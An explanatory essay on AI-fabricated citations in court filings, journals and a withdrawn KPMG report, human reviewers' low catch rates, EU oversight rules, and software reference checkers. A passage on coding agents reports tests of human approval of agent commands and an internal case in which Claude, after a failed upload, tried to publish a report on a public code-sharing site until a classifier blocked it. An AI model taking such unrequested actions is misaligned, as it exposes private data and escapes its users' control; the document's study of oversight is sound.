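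Courts have a safeguard that journals lack, because the other side gains by finding faults. In one dispute, Citibank pointed out in its reply that the plaintiff's brief cited nonexistent cases, and the plaintiff apologised. But opponents miss fake citations too. An ABA Journal article of June 2026, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, describes judges who reprimanded lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, the judge refused to award those lawyers fees or other relief as a result.

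The problem may have peaked, based on Charlotin's figures for 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the decline is not evidence that people check more carefully.

Some of the fall may also reflect a delay in recording cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Without the 1,390 cases from 2026, the new total is 944, about 230 more than Charlotin had found by then. If a quarter of the older cases were found only later, the most recent quarters are probably incomplete too, and the third quarter was only 19 per cent below the first.

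The kind of error is also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Such errors, which only a support check catches, were already common. In 11 of the 50 entries from November 2025, courts found no invented sources, only false quotations, misrepresentations of real sources, or outdated law.

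Specialised software doesn't remove the need to check sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current tools are probably better. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people who submitted hallucinated material had most often used chatbots.

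### A consulting firm's report about AI

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to serve customers. GPTZero, the company that scanned the NeurIPS papers, checked all 45 of the report's citations and published its findings in June 2026. Only five were accurate. Another 28 gave a wrong title, author or date for a source that GPTZero could trace, and the remaining 12 were too vague for it to identify the source.

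GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* also lists whether each source that its staff could identify supports the claim in the report. Combining the two lists gives this result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Unidentifiable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

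Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 14 (42 per cent) did not support the claim they were cited for, about five times the rate of major errors in medical articles. The accurate citations supported their claims no more often than the altered ones, though five are too few for a real comparison. Someone who checked only that each source existed would have missed most of the report's errors.

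Many of the unsupported claims look like the output of a system that was told to find AI agents and reported them even where there were none. According to the report, a Japanese railway company used AI agents to predict disruptions, but the closest source was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The source for a claim about a Dutch telecoms company referred to human agents.

GPTZero sells software for finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified its findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them, and KPMG withdrew it and began an investigation.

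GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool and that nobody there checked the citations, the claims or the sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the work that system did. Someone may also have reviewed the report and noticed nothing wrong. A firm can require a check if nobody made one, but if a reviewer missed the problems, it has to change how the check is done.

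The report was online for over seven months before GPTZero audited it. In that time, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper repeated its claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Google's Gemini citing it. Anyone who then asked a chatbot for evidence could be given KPMG's claims with a reputable name attached, as happened with Williamson's phantom article.

Similar problems have been reported at the other three of the four largest firms. GPTZero had earlier reported hallucinated citations in work by Deloitte and Ernst & Young, and in August 2026 TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described fabricated citations and fake footnotes in several PwC reports. But GPTZero uses an automated search to find suspicious reports, so these cases provide little evidence of how common the problem is among the thousands of reports that consultants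 publish.

### Errors that nobody records

Neither the court database nor the exposed reports can show how often people catch invented sources. For a lawyer who drafts with AI, the catch rate is the share of invented cases in the draft that the lawyer removes before filing. Charlotin's database contains none of the removed cases, because a lawyer who deletes a fake case has no reason to tell anyone. It also omits fakes that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed, and fakes that a judge noticed but did not write about.

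We can't calculate how often people catch invented cases before filing from the database's 2,334 known failures, because we don't know how many filings people corrected. Assuming courts notice every fake that reaches them, the catch rate would be about 98 per cent if people had removed invented cases from 100,000 other filings, but 30 per cent if they had done so in only 1,000.

The share of lawsuits with documented AI errors is the wrong measure of how well people check AI output. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, which is about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the count covers only errors that somebody caught. The 40 million also include every lawsuit in which nobody used AI, and every one in which the AI made no mistake, so there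 was nothing to catch.

Charlotin concludes from the data that hallucinations are not a major problem, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That may well be true of the courts' workload, but it doesn't show that lawyers and litigants are good at catching fabrications, and the headlines about fake cases don't show that they are bad at it.

An error caught in time becomes known only if the person involved talks about it. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, describes one of his own in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (Lin, 2026), an interview with a Chinese business newspaper. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary that he planned to submit to a journal. He researches AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so he made a point of checking all of his. After several rounds of revision and further checks, he submitted the commentary,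 and an editor at the journal queried one of the references. The chatbot had added a reference to a work that did not exist, and he had missed it.

He had asked for help with the writing, not for new sources, and may not have expected the list to change. It is unclear from the interview whether he overlooked the false entry while checking or the chatbot added it in a later revision. If the chatbot added it later, even a perfect check of the earlier version would have missed it, so an author who uses AI up to the last draft has to check that draft.

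Topaz says the experience shook him and led to the audit. Because the editor caught the reference before publication, the audit would not have counted it. One story can't show how often careful authors miss invented references or how often editors notice them, but Topaz had the expertise, the motive and the warning that most authors lack, and he still missed this one.

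## How much a human reviewer can be assumed to catch

Rules that make a person responsible for checking an AI system's output rarely state how many errors that person should catch. The evidence on references allows a rough estimate of how many errors one reviewer, or several together, would catch.

### From one reviewer to several

A reviewer catches an error only by checking the item that contains it and then recognising that it is wrong. If *p* is the probability of checking the item and *q* is the probability of recognising the error once checking, the reviewer's catch rate is

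*c* = *p* × *q*

In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers presumably read the methods sections that contained the planted flaws, so most of their misses came from a low *q*, the chance of noticing an error in something they check. A search usually exposes a fabricated reference, so *q* should be close to 1 for fabricated references, and the catch rate is roughly the share of references that reviewers look up.

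Now suppose that *n* people review the same manuscript, that they all have the same catch rate, and that they work independently, so that one person's miss makes another's no more likely. The probability that all of them miss a given error is

(1 − *c*)^*n*

One estimate of *c* comes from published papers. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, about 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references in a set of biology preprints survived journal publication. If three people, perhaps two reviewers and an editor, each had an independent chance to catch them, then (1 − *c*)^3 = 0.853 and *c* is about 0.052, so each person caught roughly one fabricated reference in twenty. At that rate, a journal would need about 57 people to catch 95 per cent.

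Other values of *p* and *q* give very different results:

| Items checked (*p*) | Errors recognised (*q*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Caught by three reviewers | Reviewers needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 100% | 5.2% | 15% | 57 |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 17% | 49 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 66% | 9 |

The bottom row resembles the *BMJ* trial, if its reviewers read everything. The second row is closer to what one might expect for quotation errors, which a reviewer can catch only by opening the source and correctly judging what it supports.

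All these numbers are illustrative. The 85.3 per cent figure leaves out rejected papers and counts references that authors cut for unrelated reasons as caught. Nobody knows how many people had a chance to notice each reference. If authors routinely drop one reference in ten while revising, each of the three people caught less than 2 per cent, and catching 95 per cent would take about 168 people. In the extreme case where journals rejected every unpublished preprint because of its references, each person caught about 28 per cent, and nine people would be enough.

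### What extra reviewers add

If the three people had each looked up one reference in five and recognised every fake, together they would have caught 49 per cent of the fakes, not 15. The simplest explanation is that people look up fewer than one in five. In the *GhostCite* survey, only two of the 30 reviewers said they frequently click on a DOI to verify that a paper exists. If those two checked every reference and the other 28 checked none, the average catch rate would be about 7 per cent, and three reviewers would together catch 19 per cent. That is close to the observed 15 per cent, but an estimate based on two people's answers is unreliable.

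Reviewers may also miss the same errors. Suppose every reviewer notices the 15 per cent of fabricated references that look absurd, and none notices the 85 per cent that look genuine. Three reviewers, or even 57, would then catch the same 15 per cent as one. Real cases are less extreme, but whenever some errors are harder to notice than others, a group catches fewer of them than the formula gives for its members' average catch rate.

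*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which invented references always named a real journal. Of the invented references, 18 per cent included a web link, compared with 5 per cent of genuine ones. A reviewer who judges a reference by its journal or its link will accept most of these fakes, and so will a colleague who relies on the same signs.

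Asking the same chatbot twice isn't an independent check either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes another early test in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same invented titles with different years.

People also check less when they believe that someone else is checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone would look up 20 per cent of the references, but each of three reviewers looks up only a third as many and trusts the others to do the rest. Because they don't coordinate, some of their lookups overlap, and together they check 19 per cent of the references, slightly less than one reviewer working alone.

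We can't tell from the survival figure which explanation is right, because each can produce a total between 15 and 20 per cent. They differ in what a fourth reviewer would add. The total would rise from 15 to 19 per cent if reviewers are independent and each catches 5.2 per cent, but it would hardly change if they all miss the same errors or divide a fixed amount of effort among themselves.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

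Reviewers may overlook fabricated references partly because they seldom encounter one. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues first studied the effect systematically, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of targets, up from 7 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

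Experts are also prone to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, American airport security officers, and drivers looking out for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, but those rates also reflect how hard the targets are to see.

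Part of the effect may come from a sensible adjustment. An observer who is unsure needs some threshold for deciding that a target is there, which psychologists call a criterion. If a target is present with probability *π*, and a miss is as costly as a false alarm, the best rule is to report a target only when

(likelihood of the evidence if a target is present)/(likelihood if it is absent) > (1 − *π*)/*π*

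The right-hand side is 1 when half the trials contain targets and 99 when one trial in a hundred does. In the second case, the observer should demand far stronger evidence before reporting a target, and will miss more of the faint ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of many experiments in terms of shifts in this threshold. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, the threshold should move less than this rule implies.

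*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can also miss rare targets because they get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and respond too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention.

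Fabricated references are rarer than the targets in these experiments. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* puts the rate in AI survey papers at 0.14 per cent, or about one in 700. At that rate, a reviewer who looked up every reference in papers with 50 references each would find an average of one fake per 14 papers. About 2.6 per cent of the 2025 computational linguistics papers had a fabricated reference, so someone who reviewed ten such papers a year would see an affected one about every four years. Submissions probably contain more fakes than published papers, but a reviewer could still go years without seeing one.

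Even so, the loss that Wolfe and colleagues found is too small to explain a catch rate of 5 per cent, since their observers still caught 70 per cent of the targets at the lowest prevalence. But those observers had to look at every image before answering, whereas a reviewer can submit a report without looking up any references. With references, rarity is therefore more likely to reduce *p* than *q*, because people who never find a fake stop looking for one. Nobody appears to have tested this. An experiment could vary the share of fakes across a series of manuscripts and record how many references each reviewer looks up.

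The same research also gives a reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer is enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that searching in pairs did not increase the detection of rare targets.

### Trusting a source that changes

A reviewer who skips most checks may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose a check costs *k*, the item is wrong with probability *π*, and catching an error prevents a loss of *L*. The check is worth making only if

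*π* × *q* × *L* > *k*

About 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central papers from 2025 were fabricated. At one minute per lookup, a reviewer would need about six hours, on average, to find one. Few unpaid reviewers would think that worth their time. The reviewer also does all the work of checking, while readers get most of the benefit, so reviewers will check less than readers would like even if everyone is rational.

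This reasoning fails when the source of the references changes and the checker doesn't know. In the study by Walters and Wilder, 18 per cent of GPT-4's references were fabricated, and a reviewer checking those would have found a fabrication about every six minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current systems that search the web do much better. But a finished reference list doesn't show whether the author took it from a library database or from a chatbot without web search, so reviewers can't adjust how much they check to the source.

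People who use AI systems directly know which one they are using, but may not know how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. It therefore describes what a model does when it doesn't know, and is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also from the firm, give these rates for October and November 2026:

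| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

A user needs to know what share of all questions a model gets wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, so it was wrong on just under 5 per cent of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon, which knew less and guessed less, was wrong on about 2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in the test, at 79 per cent, but its net score of 67 (correct minus incorrect answers) implies that it was wrong on about 12 per cent, roughly six times Argon's rate. The questions test recall of facts, so none of these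 figures is a rate of fabricated references. The questions are also hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

The rate can also change sharply from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50 to 59 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly tripled between the two Gemini models. The amount of checking that suited one model could therefore be too little or too much for its successor.

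Someone who rarely checks a model's answers will be slow to notice if a newer model makes more errors. Suppose a person verifies one answer in twenty, and the share of wrong answers rises from 2 to 5 per cent. On average, a check would first expose an error after 1,000 answers from the older model and 400 from the newer one. Most people would have changed models again before they could tell the difference. Skipping checks saves time, but it also leaves the person with less evidence about whether skipping them is still safe.

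### Oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

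None of this is binding yet. Amendments that took effect in 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the rules apply from August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

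Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't set a catch rate. The system's design and the overseer's authority can make intervention possible, but the overseer may still see no reason to intervene. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since wrong advice misled many of the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues despite their training. The two-person rule is more demanding, and the word "separately" is important because two people who each catch 30 per cent of false matches would together catch 51 per cent if they worked independently, but only 30 per cent if the second always deferred to the first.

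The best-known critic of such rules is Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. An op-ed he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), extends the criticism to "meaningful" human involvement, a phrase policymakers often use to distinguish real oversight from rubber-stamping.

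Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should show that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan to use, and then submit that case to public review. Under this approach, an agency would have to estimate how often a reviewer examines a decision and how often the reviewer recognises a bad one, instead of simply naming a reviewer.

The citation evidence supports only part of Green's argument. It gives good reason to doubt that a reviewer will catch most errors, but reviewers are able to catch fabricated references and miss them because they don't check. Green has pointed to a similar practical cause, a shortage of time, which is easier to fix than an inability to judge. According to Hindi's *Green* (2025), he told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

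Human review also has benefits that a catch rate doesn't measure. A person who signs off on a decision can explain it, correct it and face consequences for it, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did. People may also know things that aren't in any system's records, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug or that two companies in a report have merged. And reviewers may catch the most harmful errors even if they miss most of the others. Suppose one error in ten is gross, these gross errors cause 90 per cent of the harm, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the rest. The reviewer then catches 12.5 per cent of all errors but prevents over 70 per cent of the harm.

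Some evidence supports this last defence. The *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a fundamental flaw, more often than any other error, and arXiv's moderators turn away many manuscripts with fabricated references although they don't systematically check reference lists. But a serious error can also be inconspicuous, such as a wrong drug dose, which is a single number in an otherwise sensible sentence.

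Accountability is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching the error. Punishing an author who skipped a one-minute search is fair, and may make other authors more careful. It is much harder to justify blaming a caseworker who has two minutes to review each of 200 automated decisions a day.

### From references to commands and code

Many AI systems now act as agents that run commands, edit files and use other software on a person's behalf. These agents must often ask permission before each action that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests.

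A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch, because if fewer than 3 per cent of the requests were dangerous, users could have rejected all of those. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic ran a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

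The decline during a session is consistent with people adjusting to a source that seems safe, but fatigue could also explain it. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated classifier would replace most of these requests by default. Still, the test is more direct evidence about how people approve an agent's actions than anything in the citation record.

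It also allows a test of whether a person's misses are independent of the software's. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. If the misses were independent, the testers would have blocked 13.6 per cent of those 116, or about 16, but they blocked six. The commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to catch, so human review added less to the software than the formula predicts.

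In this case, people failed at a check that took almost no effort. The dangerous command was on the screen in front of the tester, whereas a reviewer has to leave the manuscript to search for a reference. Inconvenient lookups are therefore not the only cause of low catch rates. The citation evidence probably applies well to any task in which a person approves a long series of similar items, nearly all harmless, and has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

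The comparison with citation checking transfers less well to decisions that are few and substantial. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This shows that the same people read and push back when deciding what to do next, though not that they are good at finding mistakes in plans, since some of the rejections must be matters of taste. A closer parallel in publishing would be a reviewer's judgement of a paper's main argument.

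A harmful action that a reviewer misses can also be harder to undo than a false reference. A journal can correct a reference years later, but nobody can recall private data once an agent has posted it on a public website. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A catch rate of 14 per cent might be tolerable when errors can be undone, but it gives very little protection when they can't.

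Code review resembles both kinds of citation check. Software can easily establish whether a program runs and passes its tests, much as a database search can establish whether a paper exists. Checking whether the program does what its user needs is more like a support check, because the reviewer has to understand both the code and its purpose. Faulty code is often easier to notice than a faulty citation because it crashes or produces an absurd result. But tests catch only the mistakes their author thought of. If the same AI system writes a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both, and the reviewer will see a program that passes.

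## What makes checking happen

Reviewers miss most fabricated references because they don't look them up, but software can look them up instead. Russinovich and colleagues say one large scan with their program RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper. A reviewer would need most of an hour to search for one paper's references by hand.

### How software looks up a reference

According to Russinovich's online documentation, the program RefChecker first divides the reference list into entries and each entry into a title, authors, year and other details. An LLM usually does this, because reference styles vary. The program then searches for each work in five databases. Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref cover most fields, and the other two specialise in computing and computational linguistics.

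A reference gets a closer look if no database contains it, its DOI belongs to a different paper or its link is broken, but not if the only error is a wrong year. It also gets one if it names three or more authors and fewer than 60 per cent of them match the real ones.

For each doubtful reference, an LLM searches the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count, which should stop phantom works like Williamson's from passing only because other people have cited them. If the LLM finds the work, RefChecker compares the reference with the details the LLM found. Each doubtful reference is then rated as likely to be fabricated, unlikely to be fabricated or uncertain.

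The documentation includes a sample report on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most of today's LLMs. The report lists 55 errors and 16 warnings for 68 references. One "error" is that the paper cites Minh-Thang Luong, who is listed in the database as Thang Luong. Such flags don't indicate fabrication, but an editor who receives 71 of them about a sound paper will soon stop reading them.

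### How often the tools are right

Badalova and Mayr tested four other tools on the same 104 references as RefChecker. The references came from three documents, and 33 of them had a problem, such as an invented title or a wrong DOI.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
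| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its warnings were useless in this test. It is designed for papers in the layout of one computational linguistics conference, which may explain the result. The sample is also small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document.

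Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CiteAudit*. They collected 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from real manuscripts and scholarly databases. They also made 2,500 false references by altering genuine ones, for example by swapping a technical term in the title or inventing a co-author, and mixed these with another 3,586 correct references.

| System | Real fakes caught | Correct references flagged | Made-up fakes caught | Correct references flagged |
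|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 97% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 91% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 99% | 94% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 72% | 17% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 26% | 67% | 26% |

Shi and colleagues' own tool, CiteAudit, did best overall. It searches the web first, then scholarly databases, whereas the researchers found that general-purpose chatbots didn't reliably search even when told to. Developers have since replaced the chatbots in the table, so these figures are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

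When fabricated references are rare, even a checker with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false alarms. About 27 in 10,000 references in recent biomedical papers are fabricated. At the rates in the first two columns, CiteAudit would catch about 26 of the 27 but also flag about 515 genuine references, so only one warning in 21 would be right. With RefChecker's false-alarm rate in the smaller test, about one warning in 190 would be right. No journal could fairly reject papers on such warnings alone.

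### People confirm what software flags

In 2026, the AI conference ICLR used software to find suspicious references and people to judge them. According to ICLR, the software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

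Area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, therefore looked at the flagged references first. The programme chairs then rechecked all of them, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and gave authors a way to appeal.

ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without a full review for all kinds of rule violations, but it doesn't say how many involved references. GPTZero had found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for the conference, and human reviewers had evidently missed some of them. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune that ICLR then hired the company to check future submissions.

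This division of labour suits human attention because it removes most of the dull lookups and makes the remaining ones more likely to reveal a problem. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reports a corrected audit of AI survey papers in which software confirmed 93 per cent of the 9,281 references and left 326 that needed a person's judgement. Thirteen of those were fabricated, or one in 25, compared with about one in 700 in the full list. At a minute each, the 326 lookups take between five and six hours, instead of the 155 hours needed for all 9,281.

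The person also has to give a verdict on every flagged item, whereas an ordinary reviewer can skip the reference list. People are good at judging these items, since they can see that a translated title and its original belong to the same paper.

However, the people only see what the software flags, so they can't catch anything it misses. ICLR's extra rounds of checking mainly protected honest authors from false accusations.

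Fabricated citations built from real works are the hardest for software to catch. Nine of the 13 fabrications in the survey papers were of this kind. One gave the correct arXiv number for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who clicked the link would have found a paper with almost the same title.

The first automated pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but these included only five of the 13 fabricated ones. The other eight had titles that resembled real ones, so they were among 277 partial matches. Catching all 13 meant reviewing 326 references instead of 49. The first pass also didn't compare authors, so it would have accepted a reference that gave a real paper's exact title with invented authors.

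### Penalties

Conferences and preprint servers now punish authors who leave fabricated references in their papers. ICLR treats such references as an ethics violation, and can also reject a reviewer's own submission if their report contains them. The general penalties for ethics violations at NeurIPS include revoking a paper's publication and informing the author's employer (NeurIPS, 2026).

The one-year arXiv ban that Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported in May may hurt authors less than the restriction that follows it. After the ban ends, arXiv will post an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them, according to 404 Media. This removes most of arXiv's value for researchers who use it to publicise results before review. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argues that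 if authors didn't check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks a fake reference deserves the equivalent of a speeding ticket. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that other academics called him dishonest for saying so.

There is little evidence that these penalties change behaviour. arXiv doesn't appear to have published how many authors it has banned, and no study seems to have compared authors' habits before and after the rule. ACL told authors to verify every citation, but later found fabrications in over 100 accepted papers. Since 2023, courts have fined lawyers for citing invented cases, yet the number of recorded incidents kept growing until early 2026. Both problems might have been worse without the penalties.

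A penalty also deters people only if they expect to be caught. Suppose an author thinks there is a one in 100 chance that their reference list contains a fabrication and a one in ten chance that arXiv would notice it. If a ban would cost them the equivalent of 200 hours of work, the expected cost of not checking is

200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2 hours

The expected penalty is 12 minutes, so an author who cares only about the penalty won't spend 50 minutes looking up references. If software raised the chance of detection to 95 per cent, the expected penalty would be nearly two hours, and checking would be worthwhile. The likely weakness of arXiv's rule is enforcement, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests. Routine screening would do more to fix this than a harsher ban, and the same software would let authors check their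 own reference lists in minutes.

### Software that reads the source

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder to automate. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tried two methods using LLMs from 2024. In the first, they gave the model the citing paragraph and the full text of the source. In the second, software picked the five sentences in the source most relevant to the claim, and the model judged the claim against those.

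The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 69 per cent of citations correctly with either method. That may be only eight points better than approving every citation, which would have scored 61 per cent if 39 per cent of the test citations were wrong, as in the larger collection they came from.

The model found 55 of the 220 errors when it had the whole source and 113 when it had only the five sentences. Overall accuracy was the same, so the second method must have produced roughly 58 more false alarms. The team then used the second method on 2,898 citations of highly cited papers, and it judged 34 per cent of them wrong. That isn't a reliable error rate, because the method misses about half of the real errors and also flags sound citations.

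Current LLMs are much stronger and would probably do better, but a test can't measure how much better unless people agree on the right answers. The human raters who labelled these citations had low agreement, with a kappa of only 0.31, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical audits. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings of a vague claim.

The five-sentence method could be useful even if nobody trusts the model's verdict. A reviewer who sees a claim next to the most relevant passages can often judge a citation in a minute or two, without searching a 20-page paper. But the software may pick the wrong passages and leave out a crucial limitation.

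### Models that check their own links

An AI system can also check its sources before a person sees them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested this with a small program that checks whether a web link opens. If the page is missing, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. An archived copy shows that the link once led to a real page. If there is no copy, the AI probably invented the link.

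Three LLMs answered 435 questions with this program available, and could replace bad links before giving their final answers. The share of dead links fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The paper also reports that 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 0.6 per cent for all dead links. Either figure would be a large improvement. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. Most of the unclassified links in a sample worked in an ordinary browser.

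Self-correction worked here because the models received new information from outside, but a model also has to use that information. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the same checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5 per cent of its final links were dead.

The experiment didn't test whether the linked pages supported the claims. A model that has to replace a dead link may simply substitute a live page on the same subject, which would make the answer look better sourced without making it more accurate.

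### A warning light for physicians

Another approach is to tell people which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The set-up was similar to the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, but the advice came from GPT-5.1 and every physician received errors in three of the six cases.

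Half of the physicians also saw a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. These physicians were shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs from different companies rated their confidence in the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were completely confident, and orange otherwise.

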